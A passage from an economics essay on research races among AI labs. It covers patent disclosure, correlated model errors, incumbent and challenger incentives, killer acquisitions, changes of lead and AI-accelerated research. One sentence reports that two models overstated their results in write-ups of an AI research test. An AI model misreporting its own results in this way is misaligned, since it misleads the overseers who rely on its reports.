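The losses could be large. In one of Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough calculations, competition produces only about 28% of the value of the best allocation of researchers, mainly because those who lose a race repeatedly bear the cost of moving to another problem. That figure depends on assumptions about the moving cost and the spread of problem values. The model also doesn't distinguish between different approaches to the same problem, so it leaves out a benefit of crowding.

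Patents are a poor remedy for these problems. They reward whoever finds a solution, but nobody owns the unsolved problem, so nobody has a reason to limit the effort spent on it. Bryan and Lemus add that a policy to correct the direction of research would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A patent office or prize committee rarely knows what those inventions were.

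### Does disclosure reduce duplication?

If firms repeat each other's work because they can't see it, publishing results earlier should reduce the duplication. A change in American law let economists test this. Until 2000, the US patent office generally kept applications secret until it granted a patent. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, it began to publish most of them 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with unaffected European patents on the same inventions. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often. Very similar patents came to overlap less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. The declines in overlap and abandonment suggest that inventors were learning about earlier work in time to avoid repeating it.

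News of failure may be even more useful, because a firm that hears of a dead end can avoid it. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how drug companies react when a competitor drops a project. The exit leaves more of the market to the remaining firms, which gives them a reason to continue, but it may also be a sign that their own drugs won't work. Krieger found that the second effect was stronger. When the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own projects.

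Both studies concern industries with unusually good records, since patent applications describe inventions in detail and drug trials are hard to hide. AI labs have no similar duty to report a failed training run, so several of them could pay for the same expensive mistake. However, disclosure does not always increase variety, because although news of a rival's failure drives firms away from an approach, news of a success may draw them toward it.

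### How similar are the frontier labs?

Frontier labs start from much the same methods. Nearly all of them build on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. They train it to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to make it more useful.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived within a few months of each other. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek and Google released previews before the end of the year, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. Several labs may already have been pursuing the same idea, or they may have changed course when they saw that o1 worked. Dasgupta and Maskin stress how much it helps just to know that a problem can be solved. They cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that some 25 organizations could have built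 one by the end of 1947 if they had known it was possible.

The models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying from two companies may therefore protect a customer from errors less than it seems to.

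Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead very different systems. The study also predates the models of late 2026. It is better evidence that rival models share weaknesses than that rival labs waste money, because similar answers don't show that two labs ran the same experiments.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Both were testing unreleased models at the time. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. This looks like one of Merton's multiples, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether the companies found the same weakness or used the same approach.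 OpenAI also had reason to think such work was possible, because in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher.

Even if the two companies found exactly the same thing, the second discovery was useful because it showed defenders that more than one lab could find the weakness, so perhaps an attacker could too. Both companies rescheduled their own move to newer cryptographic standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

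### Correlated failures and early release

When rivals use similar methods, their models are also likely to fail in the same ways. Suppose that two models each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. The chance that both have one is 1% if the flaws are independent, but 10% if the models are so alike that they always share their flaws. A hospital that kept the second model as a backup would then find that it failed along with the first, and a lab that used one model to check another's work could miss the errors they share.

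Similarity can also affect when firms release their models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release a model immediately or test it before release. A firm that releases early finds out whether its model is safe, and can withdraw it if it isn't. It also keeps more than half the market if its rival releases later.

Suppose tests are perfect and each model has a 50% chance of being safe. In each period, a safe model earns $1 billion if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker $1.2 billion in liability. Releasing without a test therefore loses $100 million on average, and the two firms would do best jointly by waiting. But if both models turn out to be safe, a firm that released first keeps 80% of the later market instead of 50%, which is worth an extra $300 million.

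That advantage matters more when the models are more alike. If their risks are independent, both are safe 25% of the time, so going first brings an expected gain of $75 million. This is less than the $100 million loss, so a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to release early, it will do the same, because the two then share the market and each bears only $50 million of the loss. If the models are always either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe 50% of the time and the expected gain doubles to $150 million. Each firm then releases early whatever its rival does and expects $200 million over the two periods, although each would expect $250 million if both waited.

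Similarity between firms' models can also delay release. When tests are poor, a firm may learn most about its own model by watching what happens to a similar one. Choi and colleagues find that both firms may then hold back, each hoping the other will go first, even when they would jointly gain from an early release. So similarity makes premature release more likely mainly when firms have good tests and a lot to gain from being first. Choi and colleagues also assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. An early release would be much more dangerous if firms could not do this.

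Choi and colleagues recommend policies that reduce the advantage of being first or make AI systems less alike, such as giving academic researchers more access to computing and data. They also favor public support for open weights, which give customers a cheaper alternative to the leader's product. But the two aims may conflict. If many companies build on the same open model, the leader's advantage may shrink, but those companies' products may also inherit the same flaws.

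## Who has more reason to innovate, the established firm or the challenger?

None of the firms in the earlier examples had existing sales to lose. Often, though, one competitor already sells the product that the discovery would displace. Economists have disagreed about whether this firm tries harder or less hard than a challenger, and one example shows why.

Suppose an established firm is the only seller of a product that will earn it $60 million over the years. A better product would earn $100 million for a firm that had the market to itself. If a challenger launches the better product, the old one still attracts some customers, so the challenger earns $50 million and the established firm earns $20 million.

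### The replacement effect

If nobody else can bring out the new product, the established firm gains only $40 million from doing so, because it gives up the $60 million profit it already had. A challenger has no such profit to give up and gains $50 million. Because of this difference, known as Arrow's replacement effect, the challenger will go ahead if development costs $45 million, but the established firm won't.

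Arrow proved the result for inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. Gilbert explains that it is less likely to hold for new products, because an established firm may be able to sell the old and new versions to different customers. If the two together earned $115 million, the established firm would gain $55 million, more than the challenger would. *Product Innovation Incentives* gives a model in which a monopolist has more reason than a challenger to add a new product whenever that product is of higher quality. Arrow's ranking is most likely to hold when the new product makes the old one obsolete for every seller.

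### Keeping the challenger out

Arrow assumed that the monopolist faced no threat. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when a challenger can get the new product too. In their model, the firm that spends the most on research always wins the patent, so the race works like an auction.

The challenger will bid up to $50 million. The established firm now earns $100 million if it wins and $20 million if it loses, so it will bid up to $80 million. It wins by paying just over $50 million, which leaves it with almost $50 million. That is less than the $60 million it had before the challenger appeared, but much more than the $20 million it would earn by losing. Innovating early to keep a rival out is called preemption. The established firm can outbid the challenger because a monopoly earns $100 million from the market, while two competing firms earn only $70 million between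 them.

An established firm may even pay for a patent it never uses. If the new product were no better than the old one, a monopolist would still earn $60 million, but two competitors might earn $25 million each. The established firm would therefore bid up to $35 million for the patent to keep the challenger out.

Preemption requires the patent to be the only way into the market. *Patent Races as Bidding Games*, a chapter of Vickers's 1985 thesis, shows how quickly the result weakens when there are other ways in. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the established firm must outbid it for both, at $50 million each, to protect a gain of $80 million. Since the two patents would cost $100 million, the established firm does better to let the challenger in.

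The result also depends on there being only one established firm. In one of Vickers's examples, a monopolist earns $36 million, two identical firms earn $16 million each, and three earn $9 million each. A monopolist would pay up to $20 million to keep out a second firm, which would pay only up to $16 million to enter. But with two established firms, each would pay only up to $7 million to keep out a third, which would pay up to $9 million to enter. Each established firm would also prefer that the other pay to keep the third out.

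Another difficulty is that a firm that loses the race can't recover its research spending, whereas a losing bidder in an ordinary auction pays nothing. The result depends on who commits first. If the established firm goes first, it has to spend $50 million to deter the challenger. If the challenger must go first, it stays out because it expects the established firm to outspend it, and the established firm wins for almost nothing. Vickers found it unfortunate that moving second is an advantage in a model of a race.

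### When nobody knows who will win

Jennifer Reinganum objected that spending more can't guarantee that a firm will win a research race. In Reinganum (1983), *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, spending more raises a firm's discovery rate, as in Lee and Wilde's race. The model starts with a drastic innovation, one so much better that sellers of the old product can't compete. In the example, the winner now earns $100 million and the loser earns nothing.

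In an auction, both firms would bid up to $100 million for this patent, so neither would have an advantage. In a research race, however, the date of success is uncertain, and the established firm keeps earning money from the old product until someone succeeds. If it does slightly less research, it is less likely to win, but it can expect to keep that income for longer. The challenger has no such income, so it spends more and is more likely to win.

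The size of the difference depends on how long the search is likely to take. Suppose the old product earns $6 million a year, which is worth $60 million at a 10% interest rate. In a slow search, a firm's discovery rate is 0.05 times the square root of its yearly spending in millions of dollars. In a fast search, it is 0.1 times the square root. The established firm's expected profit is then

(6 + own discovery rate × 100 + rival's discovery rate × what the loser keeps − yearly cost) ÷ (0.1 + both discovery rates)

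The loser keeps $20 million if the innovation isn't drastic and nothing if it is. The table shows yearly spending in the Nash equilibrium.

| | Established firm | Challenger | Challenger's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drastic, slow search** | $2.2 million | $3.8 million | 57% |
| **Drastic, fast search** | $10.3 million | $12.4 million | 52% |
| **Not drastic, slow search** | $1.3 million | $1.1 million | 48% |
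| **Not drastic, fast search** | $5.6 million | $3.8 million | 45% |

When the innovation is drastic and the search is slow, the established firm spends little more than half as much as the challenger. The wait averages almost six years in the slow search and about 18 months in the fast one. In the fast search, the established firm's old profits will soon end anyway, so they give it less reason to hold back.

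When the innovation isn't drastic, the established firm spends more, because keeping the challenger out protects its monopoly. Gilbert reports that it can spend more than twice as much as the challenger in plausible cases. However, Reinganum showed that the challenger still spends more if the innovation is close enough to drastic.

Vickers thought Reinganum overstated the role of uncertainty in overturning the preemption result. Reinganum's firms also choose their spending at the same time, whereas Gilbert and Newbery assumed the established firm could commit to its spending first. Reinganum replied that a challenger could just as easily move first, since the established firm may not know the challenger exists until the challenger invests.

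An established firm therefore has the weakest motive to innovate when it feels safe, and a weak motive when the innovation is drastic and still far off. Its motive is strongest when a challenger is close, the old product would keep some customers after the new one arrives, and getting there first would shut the challenger out. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, adds that the replacement effect disappears if anyone can enter the race and the established firm can commit to its research budget first. These forces act together in practice, and Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure them separately for disk drive makers.

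### Buying the challenger

An established firm can also let the challenger do the research and then buy the result. In the example, the two firms together earn $70 million if they compete and $100 million if one of them owns both products, so a deal would give them an extra $30 million to share. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if firms can sell patents, the firm that is better at research will win the race, and an inefficient monopolist will not need to preempt anyone. Vickers doubted that this would often apply, because competition authorities would probably block a sale that preserved a monopoly.

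Buying the challenger's project can also end the research. Suppose the challenger needs another $45 million to finish developing its product. It would continue, because it expects to earn $50 million. If the established firm owned the project, it would stop, because the new product would add only $40 million to its profits. Yet it would pay up to $40 million to buy the project and close it, because that would preserve its existing profit of $60 million, which would fall to $20 million if the challenger finished. The challenger expects a net profit of only $5 million, so it would sell for anything above that. The established firm buys the project because of the preemption motive and closes it because of the replacement effect.

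Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such purchases among drug companies. One of their examples is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a competing synthetic drug and didn't develop it.

To find out how common this was, they followed 16,015 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies, including projects that changed owners. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same biological way. After a sale, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show further development than other acquired projects. Before the sale, the two groups had developed at similar rates. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and where the patent on its own drug was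 far from expiring, which is consistent with the replacement effect.

Hiring the scientists doesn't seem to be why buyers closed projects, because only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before. Keeping the best of several projects doesn't fully explain the closures either, because the drop also appeared when the acquired company had only one. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the American competition authorities. From this evidence, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to stop a project.

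The estimate is indirect because nobody can observe a buyer's motive, and it implies that most acquisitions have some other purpose. The overall effect on society is also unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start drug projects.

In *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025) found a more mixed pattern in diabetes drugs. They followed 1,345 projects from 1997 to 2017, 144 of which were acquired, and used patent texts to measure how similar the buyer's technology was to the seller's. Early projects were more likely to end when the buyer had no diabetes research of its own. When the two companies had both similar products and similar technology, projects were less likely to end than if there had been no deal, and more patents followed. This result came from buyers that sold diabetes drugs but didn't lead the market.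 Overlapping products are therefore a reason to look closely at a deal, but they don't show that the buyer plans to end the project.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is the clearest case of an established firm in AI. Its researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and in May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but it didn't offer the public a general chatbot at the time. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for those advertisements, which wasn't a concern for OpenAI and Anthropic because they had no search business to protect.

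OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later and opened it to the public in March 2023. In April it combined its two main AI research groups, and in May 2024 it began putting AI-written answers above ordinary search results for all its American users. By late 2026 Google was among the leaders, just behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google seems to have moved from Arrow's case to Gilbert and Newbery's. While no rival offered a good chatbot, releasing one could only disrupt Google's search business. Once ChatGPT existed, holding back no longer protected that business, because OpenAI would displace some of Google's searches if Google didn't. The sequence also fits Reinganum's remark that an established firm may learn of a challenger only when the challenger acts.

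But the delay has other explanations. In December 2022 Google's managers told employees that wrong answers from a chatbot would hurt Google's reputation more than a small company's. Chatbot answers also cost more to produce than ordinary search results. Either concern could have delayed a release even if a chatbot had posed no threat to advertising. And OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so Google was not alone in underestimating the demand.

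Chatbots have not so far been a drastic innovation for search. Alphabet's search revenue kept growing through 2025, and the company could sell advertisements alongside AI-written answers. This is closer to the case where a firm profits from selling old and new products together, and it gave Google good reason to compete hard once it had started.

### Taking a stake in the challenger

Large technology companies have mostly bought minority stakes in the leading AI labs, rather than buying them outright or relying only on beating them. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 it held about 27% of the company. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Google committed about $3 billion to Anthropic between 2023 and early 2025, while developing models that compete with its own.

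A stake in the challenger works partly as insurance. Suppose the established firm in the example owns 30% of the challenger. If the challenger wins, the established firm receives $15 million from its shares on top of the $20 million from its old product, for a total of $35 million. Winning is then worth only $65 million more than losing, instead of $80 million, so the established firm has less reason to race. The two firms would still compete after the challenger's win, which benefits customers but lowers the firms' combined profit by $30 million.

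The investors had other reasons too. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing to the labs, so some of the money they invest returns to them as revenue. Microsoft also got the right to use OpenAI's models, and in February 2023 it built one into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft was a challenger in search, with a small share of the market, so it could threaten Google's search profits while risking few of its own.

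Regulators also object less to stakes than to full purchases. Britain's competition authority examined all three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation. There is little sign that the investors used their stakes to stop research, as some drug companies did with the projects they bought. The money and chips helped OpenAI and Anthropic build models that compete with the investors' own. The greater danger to competition is probably that an investor with a large stake will compete less hard against the lab it partly owns, or favor that lab when computing power is scarce.

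### Do the labs now have something to lose?

OpenAI and Anthropic were challengers in 2022, but they now have large revenues. Each new model they release takes customers from their older ones. A lab with no rivals would have a reason to delay releasing a new model until it had earned more from the current one.

An established lab with close rivals protects very little of its existing profit by delaying a better model, because it would soon lose customers anyway. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that only a few companies produce the most capable models, but others regularly offer models that would have led the field six months earlier. These models cost far less to train, and many are free to use. Such close competition resembles the fast search in the table, where the old profits make little difference to what the established firm spends.

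The same fast followers make preemption difficult. A lab can't keep rivals out by finishing first if a similar model appears within months, just as a firm gains little from buying one patent when a rival can enter with another. Goldstein and Salib expect rivals to keep following quickly, because training methods keep getting more efficient and each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in computing. They are responding to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who fear that training will become so expensive that competitors stop following. If Narechania and Sitaraman are right, a leading lab could feel safe enough for the replacement effect to return.

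Gilbert describes a later model by Reinganum in which firms compete for a series of drastic innovations. The winner of each round becomes the established firm and then spends less on the next innovation than each challenger does. If this applied to AI, a lab that took the lead would then invest less than each of its challengers, which could be one reason the lead changes so often. But AI models are rarely drastic innovations in this sense, since labs ranked second or third still have many paying customers.

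The replacement effect is easier to see in decisions about open weights. A lab that sells access to its best model would lose much of that income by publishing the model's weights. DeepSeek had few such sales to lose when it began publishing its models, and Meta earned its money from advertising. This may partly explain why they published their weights while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed, though the latter two also cite the risk of misuse.

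## Does the leader pull away, or do followers catch up?

In most of the races described so far, a firm has either made the discovery or not. In the 1980s economists began to study races with several steps, in which rivals can see each other's progress. One firm can then be ahead, and both firms adjust their spending in response.

### How a small lead can end a race

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two firms take turns paying to move toward a finishing line, and the first to cross it wins a prize. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million to each firm. Moving one step in a turn costs $10 million, two steps $40 million, three $90 million and four $160 million. A firm with no rival would move one step at a time.

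Working backward from the finish shows who wins:

- A firm with three steps left can finish in one turn and still make $10 million. If firm A has three steps left and firm B has four, B quits even if it is B's turn. It can't afford to finish at once, and if it moves closer, A will finish on the next turn.
- If both have five steps left, whichever moves first goes two steps for $40 million. The other then quits, and the winner covers the last three steps for $30 million.
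- If A has five steps left and B has six, B quits immediately. Getting within three steps of the finish would cost it $90 million, and the last three would cost another $30 million. If B moves a shorter distance, A will get within three steps first.

The same reasoning extends to longer races. Once B has quit, A has no reason to hurry, so with three steps left it spends $30 million over three turns instead of $90 million in one. In some cases in the example, the firm that moves first still wins, but these cases disappear as turns get shorter. Almost any visible lead is then enough to win a race between two equal firms.

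Vickers explains that a firm further from the finish can still be effectively ahead if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more cheaply. If the prize is worth $200 million to A and $100 million to B, A will win from seven steps away even if B is only six away. B can't afford to get within three steps of the finish in one turn. If it makes any shorter move, A can jump to four steps away, and from there A can afford to finish in one turn.

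A follower may stay out of a race even when it could win by luck. In one model by Fudenberg and colleagues, discovery is random, and a firm's discovery rate rises with its experience. One firm alone could make a profit, but two firms that both kept going until the discovery would lose money. If both carry on, the firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The other firm will then have to quit and lose what it has spent. Since it can foresee this, it never starts.

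### What keeps the follower in the race

These results depend on the leader being able to see a challenge coming and respond in time. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm chooses its speed for a period and sees its rival's choice only when the period ends. Suppose the prize is $100 million, and a firm can take one step per period for $5 million or two for $15 million. If the firms are level with six or fewer steps to go, both take two. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows to one step.

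A firm that is one step behind can still catch up. Suppose the leader has three steps left and the follower has four. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and draw level. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would be paying for speed it didn't need. In equilibrium, both firms randomize. The leader takes two steps 57% of the time, while the follower quits 89% of the time and otherwise takes two steps. The sooner firms can see each other's moves, the smaller the lead needed to end the race. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) extends this kind of race to rivals whose progress is private and changes over time.

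Separate stages of research give the follower another chance to catch up. Suppose firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final product, which is worth $100 million. Each stage has a discovery rate of 0.5 a year. The first stage costs $20 million a year and the second $10 million, and the interest rate is 10%. A firm that is alone in the second stage expects $66.7 million. If two firms reach it, each expects $36.4 million.

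Until someone makes the preliminary discovery, each firm pays $20 million a year for an expected gain of $33.3 million a year, so both compete. After one firm makes it, the other would pay $20 million a year for an expected gain of at most $18.2 million, so it quits. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a less experienced firm may keep competing in the first stage because a lucky discovery would put it ahead and could drive the other firm out. This is called leapfrogging, where a follower passes the leader without first drawing level.

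### Why rivals work hardest when they are level

When every stage is uncertain, the follower usually keeps going but makes less effort. Vickers calculated how much effort two firms make in a three-stage race where each firm's yearly cost rises with the square of its speed. In the table, 100 is the effort each firm makes when both have one stage left.

| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
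|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (level) | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 57 | 37 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 25 | 10 | 94% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 54 | 54 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 46 | 28 | 77% |
| 3, 3 (level) | 45 | 45 | 50% |

A firm's effort is proportional to what it would gain by completing its next stage. Suppose the prize is $100 million. If both firms have one stage left, each expects a profit of $33 million and would gain $67 million by finishing. If one firm has one stage left and the other has two, the leader expects $62 million and would gain $38 million by finishing. The follower expects $8 million and would gain $25 million by drawing level.

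How hard a leader works can depend more on how close its rival is than on how close the finish is. A leader with two stages left and a rival just behind makes almost twice the effort of a leader with one stage left and a rival two stages behind.

Other models give similar results. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that the leader in a two-stage race does more research than the follower, and that both do more if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader works harder and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Within a single race, then, a leader usually stays ahead, though the follower has a real chance of catching up.

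### One innovation after another

AI labs compete to build a long series of models, so the winner of one round has to defend its lead in the next. Vickers studied such a sequence with two firms. Each round is an auction for a technology better than either firm has, so the winner takes the lead. The leader's dominance grows if it keeps winning, but the firms repeatedly overtake each other if whichever one is behind wins each round.

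The outcome depends on whether the two firms together earn more when they are close or far apart. Suppose the leader earns $60 million and the follower $40 million when they are close, and $85 million and $5 million when they are far apart. If the follower wins the next round, it will be slightly ahead and earn $60 million instead of $5 million, a gain of $55 million. If the leader wins, it will be far ahead and earn $85 million instead of $40 million, a gain of $45 million. The follower therefore bids more and takes the lead.

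Now suppose the firms compete so hard on price that the follower always earns nothing. The leader earns $20 million when the firms are close and $60 million when they are far apart. Winning is worth $20 million to the follower but $60 million to the leader, so the leader pulls away. Vickers found the same contrast when firms take later rounds into account. Fierce price competition can therefore lead to a more concentrated market. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), Budd, Harris and Vickers allowed for uncertain progress and found that the gap tends to move toward the size that maximizes joint profits, though other forces, such as the cost of research effort, can outweigh this.

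This theory suggests that the leading AI lab will dominate if customers treat rival models as interchangeable and buy the cheapest one that is good enough. If closely matched labs can each earn good profits from different customers, it suggests they will keep overtaking one another. The auction model also leaves out luck, which gives followers a chance even when the leader has more to gain.

### Changes of lead among AI labs

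So far, frontier firms have repeatedly overtaken one another. According to *The Warring States Period*, Alphabet trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in the first half of 2025 and recovered with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. By mid-2026 it had fallen behind their pace again, and Anthropic arguably had the best model.

The lead changed again that autumn. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, nine points above Google's previous model (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Only selected users had access to Carbon at the time. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra was second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third. As a coding agent, Neon scored in line with Fable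 5.2 at about half the cost per task, so the ranking also depends on how much a customer cares about price.

This is roughly how level rivals behave in the staged models. But public rankings leave out AI models that labs haven't released. The OpenAI model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 was unreleased, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. A lab that ranks third publicly may have the best model internally, or the leader may be further ahead than it seems. Labs therefore learn about their rivals' progress late, and in the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, this kind of delay keeps followers competing.

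The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Unequal access to computing power may widen the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. In November the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

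A lag that stays the same in months can still become a larger gap in capability if algorithms improve faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms make computing about six times as productive each year. At that rate, a follower with the six-month lag that Goldstein and Salib describe needs about 2.4 times as much computing as the leader to match it. If the yearly gain rose to 36-fold, the same lag would require six times as much.

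### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect labs to stop overtaking each other is recursive self-improvement, in which a lab's best model helps it build the next one sooner. The leader's advantage would not grow if rivals had equally useful research tools, so it matters a great deal how much a lab gains from using models it hasn't released.

Recent evidence on how well AI does research is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This skill matters because computing is scarce even for the leading labs. Anthropic's Jared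 Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but computing is still perhaps the most important resource for research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

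The two tests measure different abilities. A model may be excellent at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined task and still be poor at finding a new method. Better choice of experiments alone could speed up a lab's work considerably, but the work that humans still had to do would limit the total gain.

Some forecasters expect that limit to disappear soon. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. That estimate is more relevant to the race than a test score, but it doesn't show how much faster that lab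 is moving than its rivals.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, modeled when an early lead in AI would grow and when it would fade. The model follows a leader and a follower, which are economies or blocs of countries. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. When hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the result once the leader's initial head start has ended:

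yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

yearly change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

The number a is negative if the follower catches up by copying and learning, and positive if better AI speeds up further AI progress enough to outweigh the copying and learning. b measures how much wider use improves AI, and c measures how much better AI increases use. d is negative because use also tends to even out. Both gaps close only if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c.

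If a and d are both −0.15 and b and c are both 0.1, equal gaps in quality and use shrink by 5% a year. If b and c are 0.2 instead, the gaps grow by 5% a year, even though each gap would shrink on its own. If a is positive and d is negative, the lead always grows, because a × d is negative. Scarce hardware slows the spread of AI, but the leader can still pull away if it earns enough from AI to keep buying more hardware than the follower.

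Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gaps tended to close in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and *a* was positive in 96% of those extreme cases. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

These shares depend on the model's assumptions and are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and that range alone made *a* positive in about five eighths of the simulations. The top of the range comes from rough assumptions about how much AI could speed up software progress and how much of the benefit rivals would fail to copy. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely. Its most useful result is the condition for divergence, which shows that a lead can grow without a sudden breakthrough.

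Lagging labs should catch up more easily than lagging countries do, because researchers can change employers and labs can rent each other's chips. But customers can also switch quickly to a better model, which gives the leader more revenue to spend on computing.

Sytsma's blocs also follow fixed rules, whereas real labs respond to each other. In Vickers's staged race, a leader reduces its effort as it gets further ahead, but the follower reduces its effort even more. When the leader has one stage left, it works about 1.5 times as hard as a follower one stage behind and 2.5 times as hard as a follower two stages behind. If AI-accelerated research gave one lab a clear lead, its rivals might get discouraged and cut their spending, which would widen the lead further.

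## Does closer competition produce more innovation?

In Vickers's staged race, rivals work hardest when they are level. Aghion, Harris and colleagues built this idea into a model of a whole economy in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2000; journal version 2001). Each industry has two firms, and a firm that is behind must draw level before it can take the lead.

Tougher competition gives firms that are level with their rivals (neck-and-neck firms) more to gain from innovating, but gives followers less. Level firms lose much of their current profit to price competition, so they have a stronger reason to get ahead, known as the escape-competition motive. A follower already earns little, and if it caught up it would face the same price competition.

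The overall effect therefore depends on how much of the time firms are level, and competition changes that too.

### A worked example

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) simplifies the model enough to solve it by hand. A leader is never more than one step ahead, because if it advances again, the follower immediately copies its previous technology. The leader therefore does no research. It earns a yearly profit of p, and the follower earns nothing.

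Level firms each earn a fraction of p, the yearly profit of a firm that is ahead. The toughness of competition, D, is one minus that fraction. If level firms collude fully, each earns half of p, so D is 0.5. If a price war leaves them with no profit, D is 1. Getting ahead therefore raises a level firm's yearly profit by D × p.

A firm pays n²/2 a year for a discovery rate of n. A follower also has a free chance of catching up by copying, which adds h to its rate. If firms value future profits as much as present ones, a level firm's best rate n0 satisfies

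n0²/2 + h × n0 = D × p

The term with h is there because easier copying shortens any lead. Solving for n0, and doing the same for the follower's rate n1, gives

n0 = −h + √(h² + 2Dp)

n1 = −(h + n0) + √(h² + n0² + 2p)

Two level firms stop being level at a combined rate of 2 × n0, and a follower draws level at a rate of n1 + h. Over a long period the industry must move in each direction equally often, so

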